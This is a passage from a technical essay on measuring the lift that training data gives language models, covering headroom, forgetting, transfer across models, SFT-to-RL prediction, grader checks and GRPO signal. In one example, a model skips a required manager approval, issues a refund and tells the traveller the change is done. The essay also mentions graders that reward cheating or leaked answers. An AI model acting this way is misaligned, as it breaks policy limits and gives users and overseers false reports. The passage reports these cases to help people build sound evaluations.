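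A company that trains a model for its own codebase is an exception, because it wants the model to learn that codebase. It should split by date instead, training on older work and testing on newer work.

### Headroom, floors and ceilings

A test can show a gain only if the model's starting score leaves room for one. Pyatkin and colleagues note that many leading models already score above 80 on IFEval, some with as few as two billion parameters. A model that starts at 82.4 can gain at most 17.6 points, however good the data is.

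Headroom also complicates comparisons between tests. After RL on instruction-following tasks, a version of TÜLU-3-8B rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. IFBench shows the larger lift, 19.1 points against 11.1. As a share of headroom, the order reverses:

share of headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

This gives 59% for IFEval and 26% for IFBench. Neither measure is the correct one, and reporting both starting scores lets readers calculate either. The real maximum may be below 100 if some tasks are broken or need equipment the developer lacks.

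A test on which the starting model scores zero cannot show that training did harm, and a pass-or-fail grader gives no credit for partial progress. A gain from zero can also overstate how much the model's skill improved. In an earlier evaluation of their office-trained model, Mehta and colleagues found that its score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from 0.0 to 16.5. The training reward had given poor attempts some credit for using tools and finishing normally, so the model may just have started attempting such tasks more often. That explanation is less likely for finance tasks, where the score rose from 25.0 to 35.1.

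A developer can check headroom by running the starting model on several candidate tests and keeping those on which it scores well above the minimum and well below the maximum. They should not then keep only the individual tasks that the model failed. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task will fail about half of them in one trial. If the developer keeps only those failures and runs the same model again, its score will rise from 0% to about 50% without any training.

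### A development set and a final test

Developers use test scores during training to choose a learning rate, a data mixture or a stopping point, and each choice favours whatever happens to do well on that test. Suppose ten checkpoints (saved copies of the model) all have a true score of 40, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the ten measured scores will be about 43 on average. If the developer reports that score as the result, about 3 points of the reported lift come from picking the highest score.

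Developers need a development set for making decisions and a separate final test, which they run after those decisions are fixed. New tasks from the training source are good enough for finding bugs and watching progress. A development set used to choose between datasets should be closer to the intended use and should not share repositories or templates with the final test. Developers also need to tune the control run on the same development set.

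Reports should also disclose choices made before training. In the office study, Toolathlon results influenced the choice of starting model and of the teacher model that wrote the SFT examples. Outside scores did not influence later decisions, such as the reward and the stopping point. Toolathlon is therefore a slightly less independent test of that training than the other benchmarks.

### Abilities that may get worse

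The training that improved TÜLU's instruction following also lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. A developer who measured only instruction following would have missed this drop. Pyatkin and colleagues observed that models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the task. For example, a model asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word may avoid repetition but write a worse recipe.

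A regression test checks abilities that the data does not target but users rely on, such as general knowledge, ordinary conversation and use of other tools. Averages can hide losses even there. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, work first released in 2025, therefore compare answers to individual questions before and after training. They count two kinds of flip:

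F = questions right before and wrong after / all questions

B = questions wrong before and right after / all questions

F is the share of answers that get worse, which measures forgetting, and B is the share that improve, which measures what Harmon and colleagues call backward transfer, an improvement on older abilities. Lift on the test equals B − F, so a lift of 2 points could come from 2% of answers improving and none getting worse, or from 20% improving and 18% getting worse.

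Some flips on multiple-choice tests come from lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. With accuracies a before and b after, the expected share of chance flips is the same in each direction:

chance flips = (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 62% because 100 answers change from wrong to right and 80 change from right to wrong. Chance accounts for 0.40 × 0.38 / 3 of the questions, or about 51 flips each way, which leaves 49 real improvements and 29 real losses. Subtracting the same number from both sides does not change the lift. The correction does not cover every source of random flips. A model that samples its words at random can give different answers on different runs,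 so it is worth running the starting model twice and counting the flips between those runs too.

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning generally caused low to moderate forgetting, where moderate means 10% to 20% of questions, with the largest losses in culture and general knowledge. Reasoning training on small datasets changed little outside maths. Models trained on narrow coding data showed much more forgetting than models trained on a broad mixture. Some of this came from a change in how the models answered rather than from lost knowledge. The coding models sometimes gave a number when the test required the letter of an option, or buried the answer in Python code. Developers can probably fix such answering problems more easily than lost knowledge.

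A regression test needs questions that the starting model answers confidently, not only those on which it is least sure. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates of open models and found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers went wrong. It also found that no single warning sign worked best for every kind of task.

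### Surge AI's coding study

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested one trained model at most of the distances described above. All three work at Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data. The model was Kimi K2.7 Code, an open coding model with a trillion parameters, further trained with a single pass of RL over 1,700 expert-written tasks.

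In 1,000 of the tasks, the model had to make a specified change to a real repository. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour, and further tests checked that existing features still worked. In the other 700, it had to produce a concrete result in a command-line environment. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, so passing 3 of 12 gave a reward of 0.25, but breaking any existing feature reduced the reward to zero.

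The researchers then ran six outside benchmarks under three harnesses. The training harness closely resembled mini-swe-agent, while Terminus 2 and Claude Code were unfamiliar.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Departure from training | Harness | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (731) | Same format, outside tasks | mini-swe-agent | 60.1 | 64.8 | +4.7 |
| DeepSWE (113)* | Larger features | mini-swe-agent | 31.0 | 43.4 | +12.4 |
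| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | Same format, unfamiliar harness | Terminus 2 | 67.4 | 82.0 | +14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (74)* | Harder tasks, open internet | mini-swe-agent | 1.4 | 12.1 | +10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (66)* | As Terminal-Bench 3 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0 | 7.6 | +7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (20)* | Work lasting hours, unfamiliar harness | Claude Code | 5.0 | 25.0 | +20.0 |

\* Released after Surge AI collected the training data.

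Mehta and colleagues strengthened the design by fixing the final checkpoint in advance, tuning no settings on the benchmarks and reporting every benchmark they ran. Four of the six did not exist when Surge AI collected the tasks, and a separate check found no overlap with any of them. The overall improvement across the benchmarks is statistically significant, although some individual gains are not.

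Terminal-Bench 4 is Terminal-Bench 3 with 8 tasks removed and 19 repaired, so the six results are not independent. The gains also do not show that training helped more on tests further from the training data. SWE-Bench Pro has the smallest gain and SWE-Marathon the largest, but SWE-Marathon's gain is a rise from one solved task to five, and the tests differ in difficulty and room for improvement.

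Evidence on unfamiliar harnesses is thinner than the two large gains suggest. On SWE-Marathon, the harness, the length of the work and its scope changed together. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an outside evaluator measured the score before training, and Surge AI ran only the trained model. Scores can depend on who runs the test. On DeepSWE, the starting model's public score was 31.0, but it scored 26.5 in Surge AI's own run. A second outside evaluator found almost the same starting score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 67.0, which makes a large error there less likely.

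To find out what had transferred, Mehta and colleagues compared the two models' work on the same tasks. When the starting model failed a DeepSWE task, it usually failed narrowly, and its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case it met nearly all of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification required and passed all 137. In other cases the starting model tested only the situations its code already handled, broke an existing feature, or checked its answer against a mistaken assumption. These near-misses help explain how a short training run could raise scores so much, because meeting the last few requirements turns a failure into a pass.

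The trained model also took fewer steps, with a median of 98 per attempt on DeepSWE tasks, against 150 for the starting model. On Terminal-Bench 3, the median fell by about a quarter, to 78. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned how to finish work more than it had learned new facts about programming. The step counts cover whole benchmarks, but the detailed comparisons are mostly of tasks that the starting model failed and the trained model solved, so they were bound to favor the trained model. The office study provides broader evidence. Across all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the share of attempts that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average amount of added code fell by almost three-quarters.

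There was only one training run, and its only control was the starting model, so the gains don't show whether Surge AI's tasks are better than others. To find out, a buyer would need a second run with the same reward and amount of training on 1,700 freely available tasks. They would also need to test for declines in areas such as conversation and general knowledge, since all six benchmarks measure coding or command-line work.

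## How far a result carries to other models, sizes and training stages

Developers rarely measure lift on the model they intend to release. To save compute, they usually train a small or older model on each candidate dataset with the same recipe and keep the data that produces the most lift. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to model size, so a fine-tuning run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes about 2% of the compute of the same run on a model with 70 billion. A team can test 20 candidate datasets on the small model with less than half the compute of one large run.

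Measuring lift on a stand-in model works only if the result also holds for the model the data is meant to train. In experiments so far, large differences between datasets have usually carried over from one model to the other, but small ones often have not. The size of the lift can change a great deal even when the datasets rank in the same order.

### Another starting model

*OpenDataArena* offers the broadest comparison of datasets across models. Each training run starts from Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-8B, makes three passes over one dataset, and ends with tests on 22 benchmarks of general ability, maths, code and reasoning. One of its best datasets is AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a large collection made up mainly of maths and coding problems with solutions from a stronger model. It ranked first in maths on both of these models:

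| Starting model | Maths before | Maths after | Lift | Code before | Code after | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 | 77.4 | +37.7 | 50.2 | 68.7 | +18.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.0 | 74.5 | +58.5 | 29.1 | 64.0 | +34.9 |

The maths lifts differ by 20.8 points, but the final scores differ by only 2.9. The data seems to have brought both models to about the same level, and Llama started lower. For a buyer with a different model, the final score of about 75 is therefore a better first guess at the result of training on this data than either lift, though a stronger model might score higher.

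A dataset can also help one model and harm another, as the finance data in *DataPrep-Bench* did. LIMO, a set of 817 maths examples, scores very well on *OpenDataArena*'s measure of gain per example, yet it lowered Llama3.1-8B's maths score. *OpenDataArena* suggests that a strong model can generalise from a handful of examples while a weaker one needs more.

To test whether dataset rankings carry over between models, the team ranked 23 datasets on Qwen2.5-7B and again on Qwen3-8B, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 when the rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

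| Domain | Rank correlation between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 |
|---|---|
| Maths | 0.90 |
| Science | 0.35 |
| Code | 0.28 |
| General | −0.32 |
| All domains together | 0.44 |

With only 23 datasets, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation between about −0.41 and 0.41 in 95% of cases. The figures for science, code and general data are therefore compatible with no relationship, and the negative correlation for general data is weak evidence that data that is good for Qwen2.5 is bad for Qwen3. The evidence of agreement in maths is much stronger. The same six datasets rank highest, in the same order, on both models, and the rankings of the other 17 have a correlation of 0.76.

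The team's explanation for the general data is that Qwen3 had already learned what those datasets teach. The training settings may also have changed with the model. For Qwen2.5, the team used a learning rate of 0.000005 on ordinary datasets and 0.00005 on datasets of long reasoning. For Qwen3, it lists only the long-reasoning settings. If it used these for every dataset, it trained Qwen3 on ordinary datasets at ten times the learning rate it used for Qwen2.5. The largest changes in the general ranking fit this second explanation. A set of maths answers from GPT-4o, which does not write long reasoning, fell from 1st to 20th, and a set of short Tulu 3 examples fell from 3rd to 22nd. The coding half of AM-Thinking, which contains long reasoning, rose from 22nd to 4th.

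Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, used more models and less data. They took 1,000 examples from each of ten English datasets, fine-tuned models of about seven billion parameters on each set, and compared ten of them on 12 benchmarks. On most models, the general instruction datasets Alpaca and UltraChat usually helped, maths data raised maths scores, and FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered most scores. But some models benefited from almost every dataset, while others barely improved with any.

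Models from the same family responded in similar ways, even after continued pretraining in Chinese or Japanese. This suggests running low-compute tests on a close relative of the target model. But "family" has a narrow meaning here. The Llama family in the experiment consists of Llama3-8B and two models built from its weights, whereas Qwen3 is a new generation that shares little more than a developer with Qwen2.5.

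Harada and colleagues also found that two datasets could complement each other on one model and conflict on another. A developer who drops a dataset because it overlaps with others on a test model should check the overlap again on the model they plan to train. The relationships between benchmarks were more stable. Scores on maths tests, for instance, rose and fell together on every model.

A large enough difference between datasets can hold across models and training methods. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compared training on problems that need the same approach as the test problems with training on problems about the same topic. Under full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, training on same-approach problems gave better results in all 16 combinations of four models and four tests, by an average of 11.1 points. A fifth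 model failed to train properly under this method. With LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, the average advantage was 12.0 points. The experiment used 450 training examples, but the advantage was 7.5 points with 150, so a smaller experiment would also have identified the better data. The results for smaller amounts come from a single run per setting.

### A larger model

Few studies directly test whether fine-tuning results carry over to larger models. In one, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-1.5B to test many ways of filtering a pool of 90,000 instruction examples, then trained a 7B model on seven of the filtered subsets. They report scores averaged over four benchmarks.

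| Subset | Score at 1.5B | Rank | Score at 7B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96 | 2 | 51.92 | 1 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 1 | 51.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 4 | 51.76 | 3 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 5 | 50.33 | 4 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 3 | 49.22 | 5 |
| 6 | 25.74 | 7 | 44.54 | 6 |
| 7 | 25.90 | 6 | 39.47 | 7 |

The rank correlation between the 1.5B and 7B results is 0.82, and 17 of the 21 pairs of subsets keep their order. A developer who chose the best subset at 1.5B would have scored 0.02 points lower at 7B than with the best subset there. The two subsets to avoid were also the same at both sizes.

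The 1.5B model was a poor guide to how much the choice of subset mattered. Subset 3 trailed the best subset by 5.9 points at 1.5B but by only 0.2 at 7B. If subset 2 had cost $500,000 more than subset 3, the 1.5B results would have made the expense look reasonable, yet the 7B model would have gained almost nothing. Subset 5 beat subset 3 by 2.8 points at 1.5B and lost to it by 2.5 at 7B. Wu and colleagues describe the agreement between the two sizes as a trend and recommend testing on the larger model before drawing final conclusions. It therefore makes sense to discard clear losers with the small model and then test the remaining candidates, including a few that trail by several points, at full size.

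Researchers have studied the question much more thoroughly for pretraining. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1B model. With 150-million-parameter models, this held for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each of these models used only about 2% of the compute of a 1B run, because it also trained on proportionally less text. Some of the errors are unavoidable, because the scores of repeated 1B runs on the same text could vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

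Magnusson and colleagues also tried fitting a curve to results at several sizes and extrapolating it to 1B. None of the eight versions they tried made better decisions than using results from a single small size with the same compute. How well small models predicted the order at 1B depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models could predict it on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, nothing much smaller than the 1B runs was useful.

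A model too weak to choose the right answer may still give it a higher probability after training on better data, and counting correct answers doesn't measure this. When Magnusson and colleagues scored their small models by probabilities instead, they could predict more than 80% of the decisions on five benchmarks, including two coding tests, with 0.01% of the compute of the 1B runs. The same approach might help when a small model scores near zero on the test a developer cares about, but it needs checking for post-training, where much of the lift can come from the way a model writes its answers.

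The 80% figure comes from pretraining, where every model starts from random weights, so it may not apply to post-training either. In post-training, a large model may already have skills that a small one still has to learn from the data, which is one way a 5.9-point gap could shrink to 0.2.

### One recipe for every dataset

Using the same learning rate for every dataset can determine which one gives the best results, as can using the same number of passes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example from pretraining in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* They trained a 125-million-parameter model separately on a web collection called DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original collection gave better results at one common learning rate. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version gave better results, both in validation loss (the error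 in predicting unseen text) and on benchmarks.

A simplified calculation for a single training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the change in validation loss is roughly

change in loss ≈ −η × a + ½ × η² × b

Here a measures how closely the update from the data aligns with the direction that reduces validation loss, and b measures how sharply the loss curves upward along that update. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 8, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 2. With a step size of η = 0.01, A reduces the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079. With η = 0.1, A reduces it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, because the loss curves more sharply along A's update.

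Wang and colleagues argue that datasets should be compared by the best result each can produce, because a developer will tune the settings for the final run anyway. They ranked 23 pretraining datasets with small models, then trained larger models of up to a billion parameters with settings tuned separately for each dataset. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. The researchers recommend rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, at which the first term of the formula dominates. *DataDecide* used one recipe per model size, so by this argument some of its 1B winners might have lost after tuning.

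The low-rate method is not ready for post-training. Wang and colleagues tested it only on single-pass pretraining, while SFT often repeats its data. More fundamentally, a low-rate run barely changes the weights, so it may never teach models to finish their answers, which produced much of the gain in the repetition experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues.

The learning rate seems to be less of a problem in SFT, at least with LoRA. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested a range of learning rates and batch sizes on nine models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples. With LoRA, a fixed rate of 0.001 worked nearly as well in every case as a tuned one. With full fine-tuning, the best rate was about 33 times lower and varied by a factor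 of about two between datasets, and it was higher when examples were longer. The customers' tasks were too different to rank the datasets against each other, so the study doesn't show how often comparing datasets at a fixed rate would lead to the wrong choice.

To check whether the ranking of datasets depends on the learning rate, a developer can train the leading candidates and the control at two or three learning rates each and compare their best results on the development set. If the order changes between neighbouring rates, the first test was not enough to tell which dataset is better. The extra runs take little compute on a small model, but the best rate for full fine-tuning may differ on the large one.

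### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

A dataset's lift can also change when more training follows. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared pretraining mixtures before and after SFT, on models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters. The agreement between the two sets of results varied widely across abilities and benchmarks. The same problem arises when a developer chooses SFT data by the score after SFT and then trains the model further with RL.

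Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, used more than a million GPU hours to test that practice. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen3-4B on maths solutions in many different ways, ran RL on the resulting models, and measured average pass@1 on seven maths benchmarks before and after the RL. Pass@1 is the average share of tasks a model solves with one attempt at each.

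In one comparison on Llama, training for more passes on fewer examples scored about 5 points higher after SFT than one pass over more varied data, but 5.9 points lower after RL. The 22-point gain that Kopiczko and colleagues got from repetition might therefore shrink or reverse if RL followed. But in most experiments, moderate repetition (two passes over half the examples) beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Training on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly during SFT but led to worse results after RL than training on a random sample. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn and probably teach it less.

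A better predictor was pass@64, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. Its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%. A second model solves every task 30% of the time, so its pass@1 is 30% but its pass@64 is almost 100%. A model learns nothing in RL from a task on which every attempt fails, so the second model can learn from many more tasks.

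To estimate pass@k for a task, a developer samples n attempts, counts the c correct ones, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four attempts, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 attempts per task to estimate pass@64.

They also tested the loss on held-out reasoning examples. As a model made more passes over the same data, its benchmark scores kept rising while this loss began to climb, a sign that the model was memorising its training examples. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure after SFT and pass@1 after RL:

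| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and passes, from one dataset | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples and passes, from one dataset | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The dataset | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| The dataset | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is not a valid way to compare datasets, because each has its own held-out examples and some text is harder to predict. It is also unreliable for comparing models. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss went with better task performance when they varied the settings for one model and dataset. However, they also found that Llama models could have lower loss than Qwen models of the same size and still do worse on the task.

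The correlations for pass@64 come from few models. The comparison of datasets on Llama used 17 fine-tuned models, split by training budget into three groups of about six, and 0.94 is the average correlation over the groups. The datasets were also fairly similar, since all were short, long, random or mixed selections from a single collection of maths solutions. The correlation could be different for data from different suppliers.

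The table leaves out Qwen3-4B. SFT raised its scores substantially, but after RL most of the fine-tuned versions did no better than the original model trained with RL alone, and some did worse. For this model, most of the lift measured after SFT had no value for a developer who planned to run RL anyway.

SFT data with faulty reasoning can also make later RL much more effective. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned a model on eight examples that had the right form but corrupted reasoning. After RL, the model reached 69.3%, compared with 35.0% for RL without SFT. The examples apparently taught the model how to lay out its work, and RL then corrected the reasoning. Across all the paper's training configurations, accuracy after SFT did not correlate significantly with accuracy after RL.

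*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that, in models that read images, SFT helps later RL less when the starting model is stronger. Testing SFT followed by RL on a small model may therefore overstate how much the SFT data will add to a large one. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recommends judging a fine-tuned model by how well it could perform after further training, as well as by its current accuracy.

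A developer can estimate how candidate models will score after RL without running RL on all of them. Kang and colleagues fitted a line between pass@64 and the final score for five of their Llama models, then used it to predict the scores of the other 12. On average over repeated random splits, the line explained 91% of the variation in those scores, compared with 55% for a line based on pass@1. One RL run took up to five days on a machine with eight GPUs, so skipping 12 runs would save up to 60 days of machine time.

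## Measuring task sets for reinforcement learning

An RL run can produce no lift even when its tasks cover the right skills. A faulty grader may reward wrong answers, or every attempt at a task may earn the same score, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. A developer can find both problems by running a few attempts per task, which takes far less compute than a training run, so these checks should come before any measurement of lift.

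### Testing the grader

A grader should reject empty answers and answers that cheat, and accept a correct reference solution. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated much of this for tasks in simulated business software, such as paying a month's approved invoices. Their graders are lists of conditions on the final records that require some changes, such as a payment for each approved invoice, and forbid others, such as a payment for an unapproved invoice.

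Before any work begins, none of the changes a task demands may already be present in the records. After the reference solution runs, every condition must hold. Each demand must also fail when the reference solution omits some step, and each prohibition must fail for at least one possible state of the records. Otherwise the condition tests nothing. A reset must restore the original records so that every attempt starts from the same state.

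These tests catch a grader that rewards doing nothing, but not one that requires more than the prompt asks for. Suppose a grader requires an email to have a particular subject line that the prompt never mentions. The reference solution passes because its author knew about the subject line, but a model that does everything the prompt asks can fail.

Attempts by a capable model exposed such faults. Of the 4,662 tasks that had passed the tests, the model failed 1,324 on all eight attempts, although they read like reasonable tasks. An AI agent examined the failures and attributed 52% to graders with requirements that had never been stated, 23% to missing or inconsistent records and tools, and 25% to tasks that were sound but hard. Repairs raised the share of tasks that the model solved at least once from 71.6% to 88.3%. The 997 repairs addressed only 33 underlying causes, so a buyer who finds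 one faulty grader should check the rest of the set for the same fault.

A very simple program can test whether a task set rewards cheating. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) tried a keyword matcher on an early version of their task set. It scored a perfect 1.000 because information attached to the prompts gave away the answers. After they fixed the leak, the same program scored 0.296.

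Graders also need to check what the model did, not what it reports. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built ThinkingBox, a set of simulated business systems whose graders inspect the records at the end of each attempt. In one task, a traveller wants to swap a hotel suite for a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. According to a Microsoft post about the system, *ThinkingBox* (2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B skipped the approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded the difference and told the traveller the change was done. A grader that read only the final message would probably have rewarded all 15 attempts.

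### Solve rates and silent groups

The usual RL method for such tasks is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of G attempts at one task, and training encourages or discourages each attempt according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every attempt at a task earns the same score, all the advantages are zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this a silent group in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the model can't learn from their scores which attempts to imitate and which to avoid.

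With a pass-or-fail grader, the share of silent groups follows from the solve rate q. If attempts are independent, all G succeed with probability q^G and all G fail with probability (1 − q)^G. Both cannot happen at once, so the probabilities add:

share of silent groups = q^G + (1 − q)^G

For groups of eight and a solve rate of 10%, this is 0.1^8 + 0.9^8, or 43%. At a solve rate of 5% it is 66%. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, and *ThinkPrior* (2026) both prove the formula, which gives these values:

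| Solve rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Larger groups of attempts are more likely to give a training signal. For a task with a 5% solve rate, going from 8 attempts to 64 cuts the share of groups that give no signal from 66% to 4%, but takes eight times the compute. Bay and Yearick show that when k of G attempts succeed, the strength of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. This value is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.50 for four, so even a single success gives an update about two-thirds as strong as the largest possible.

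A silent group can still change the model slightly, though the change contains no information from the grader. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which applies even when the advantages are zero.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so the silent share of a whole set is the average of the shares calculated for each task. Applying the formula to the set's average solve rate can be badly misleading. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its average solve rate is 50%, and the formula would predict 0.8% silent groups although every group is silent. For the 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

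Solve rates depend on the model, so the trial attempts should come from the starting model. Jiang and colleagues did this when they chose 1,516 tasks for RL on Qwen3.8-27B. The model had solved most of these tasks in one to six of eight attempts. The other 220 were repaired tasks that it had never solved. Eight failures don't prove that a task is impossible, because a model that solves a task 10% of the time will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. During training, the model solved 48 of the 220 at least once.

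A strict filter discards many useful tasks. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) kept a task only if at least two of five trial attempts succeeded. A task with a 10% solve rate would pass only 8% of the time, although 57% of its groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. The filter does help exclude broken tasks, since two successes show that a solution exists and the grader accepts it.

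Solve rates also change during training. Ellison and colleagues describe one task whose solve rate rises from 5% to 20% and another whose rate rises from 55% to 92%. With groups of eight attempts, the share of groups that give no training signal because all attempts succeed or all fail drops from 66% to 17% for the first task and rises from 1% to 51% for the second. To find tasks like the first, they trained a model briefly on 512 tasks, measured how solve rates changed across the whole pool, and favoured the promising tasks in the main run.

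On maths problems with Qwen3-1.7B, using a brief trial to choose tasks raised the share of groups with mixed results from 45.8% to 60.7% and the peak accuracy during training from 37.7% to 39.5%. Both runs drew on the same pool, so the extra 1.8 points came from how the tasks were chosen. A fair comparison of two task sets therefore needs the same selection method in both runs. It also needs to count every attempt, because runs with the same number of training steps can use different numbers of attempts. The brief trial used 14.7% as many attempts as the main run. A common alternative, which discards groups without mixed results and draws new ones, generated 1.48 times as many groups per training step as ordinary sampling.

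### Partial credit

A grader that gives partial credit makes silent groups rarer, because a group is then silent only if every attempt earns exactly the same score. If an attempt earns score s with probability p(s), the formula becomes

share of silent groups = Σ p(s)^G

where the sum runs over all possible scores. Suppose a task has five requirements, and the model meets all five in 5% of attempts, four in 25%, three in 40% and two in 30%. With a pass-or-fail grader, 66% of groups of eight are silent. If the score is the number of requirements met, the share is

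0.05^8 + 0.25^8 + 0.40^8 + 0.30^8 ≈ 0.0007

or less than 0.1%. But this works only if the failures differ. If every failed attempt meets the same number of requirements, the share is 0.05^8 + 0.95^8, which is 66% again.

The extra signal may not help much. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a group with seven scores of 0.60 and one of 0.61 produces the same advantages as a group with seven failures and one success. If the grader is a judging model whose scores vary slightly from one reading to the next, training will reinforce those random differences. Grading the same attempts twice shows how much the scores vary.

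Partial credit also rewards unfinished work. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write small web applications. Invalid code earned 0, an application that failed when it ran earned 0.1, and a working one earned between 0.2 and 1.0 depending on the requirements it met. A broken application could therefore never outscore a working one. In CrossEnv, passing the task's checks is worth up to 0.85 and finishing everything adds at most 0.15, so a model could raise its average reward considerably by getting further through each task without completing more tasks. Surge AI's coding study limited a similar risk by giving no reward to an attempt that broke an existing feature. If the developer needs finished work, the held-out score should count only finished tasks, whatever the training reward.

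### Rising reward and flat held-out scores

Training reward is the average score of the model's attempts on the training tasks. It normally rises during a successful run, but it also rises if the model memorises the tasks or learns the grader's quirks. It can change without any learning if the training software starts selecting easier tasks. Only held-out scores measure lift, so a developer should test several checkpoints on held-out tasks and plot those scores beside the reward.

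In *LegoEnv*, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on their 1,516 tasks for 252 steps, with groups of eight and a pass-or-fail reward. The held-out test was AutomationBench, 600 business tasks in simulated applications that do not appear in the training set.

| Training step | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 240 | 252 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks solved (%) | 37.6 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 41.3 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 40.3 |

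By step 40 the held-out score was between 38.3% and 41.3%, and it stayed in that range while the reward kept rising. On the tasks that had needed no repair, the reward went from 0.48 to 0.56 over the run. The run took about 34 hours on 128 GPUs, and roughly 29 of those hours came after the held-out score had levelled off.

Jiang and colleagues report a lift of 2.7 points at step 200 as their main result. The lift averages 2.2 points across the seven trained checkpoints and is 3.7 at the best one. It is not certain that there was any gain. They compared individual evaluations of the trained checkpoints with individual evaluations of the starting model in 18 pairings, and only one difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The trained model solved more tasks in 16 of the 18, which makes a small improvement plausible, although the pairings reuse the same few evaluations.

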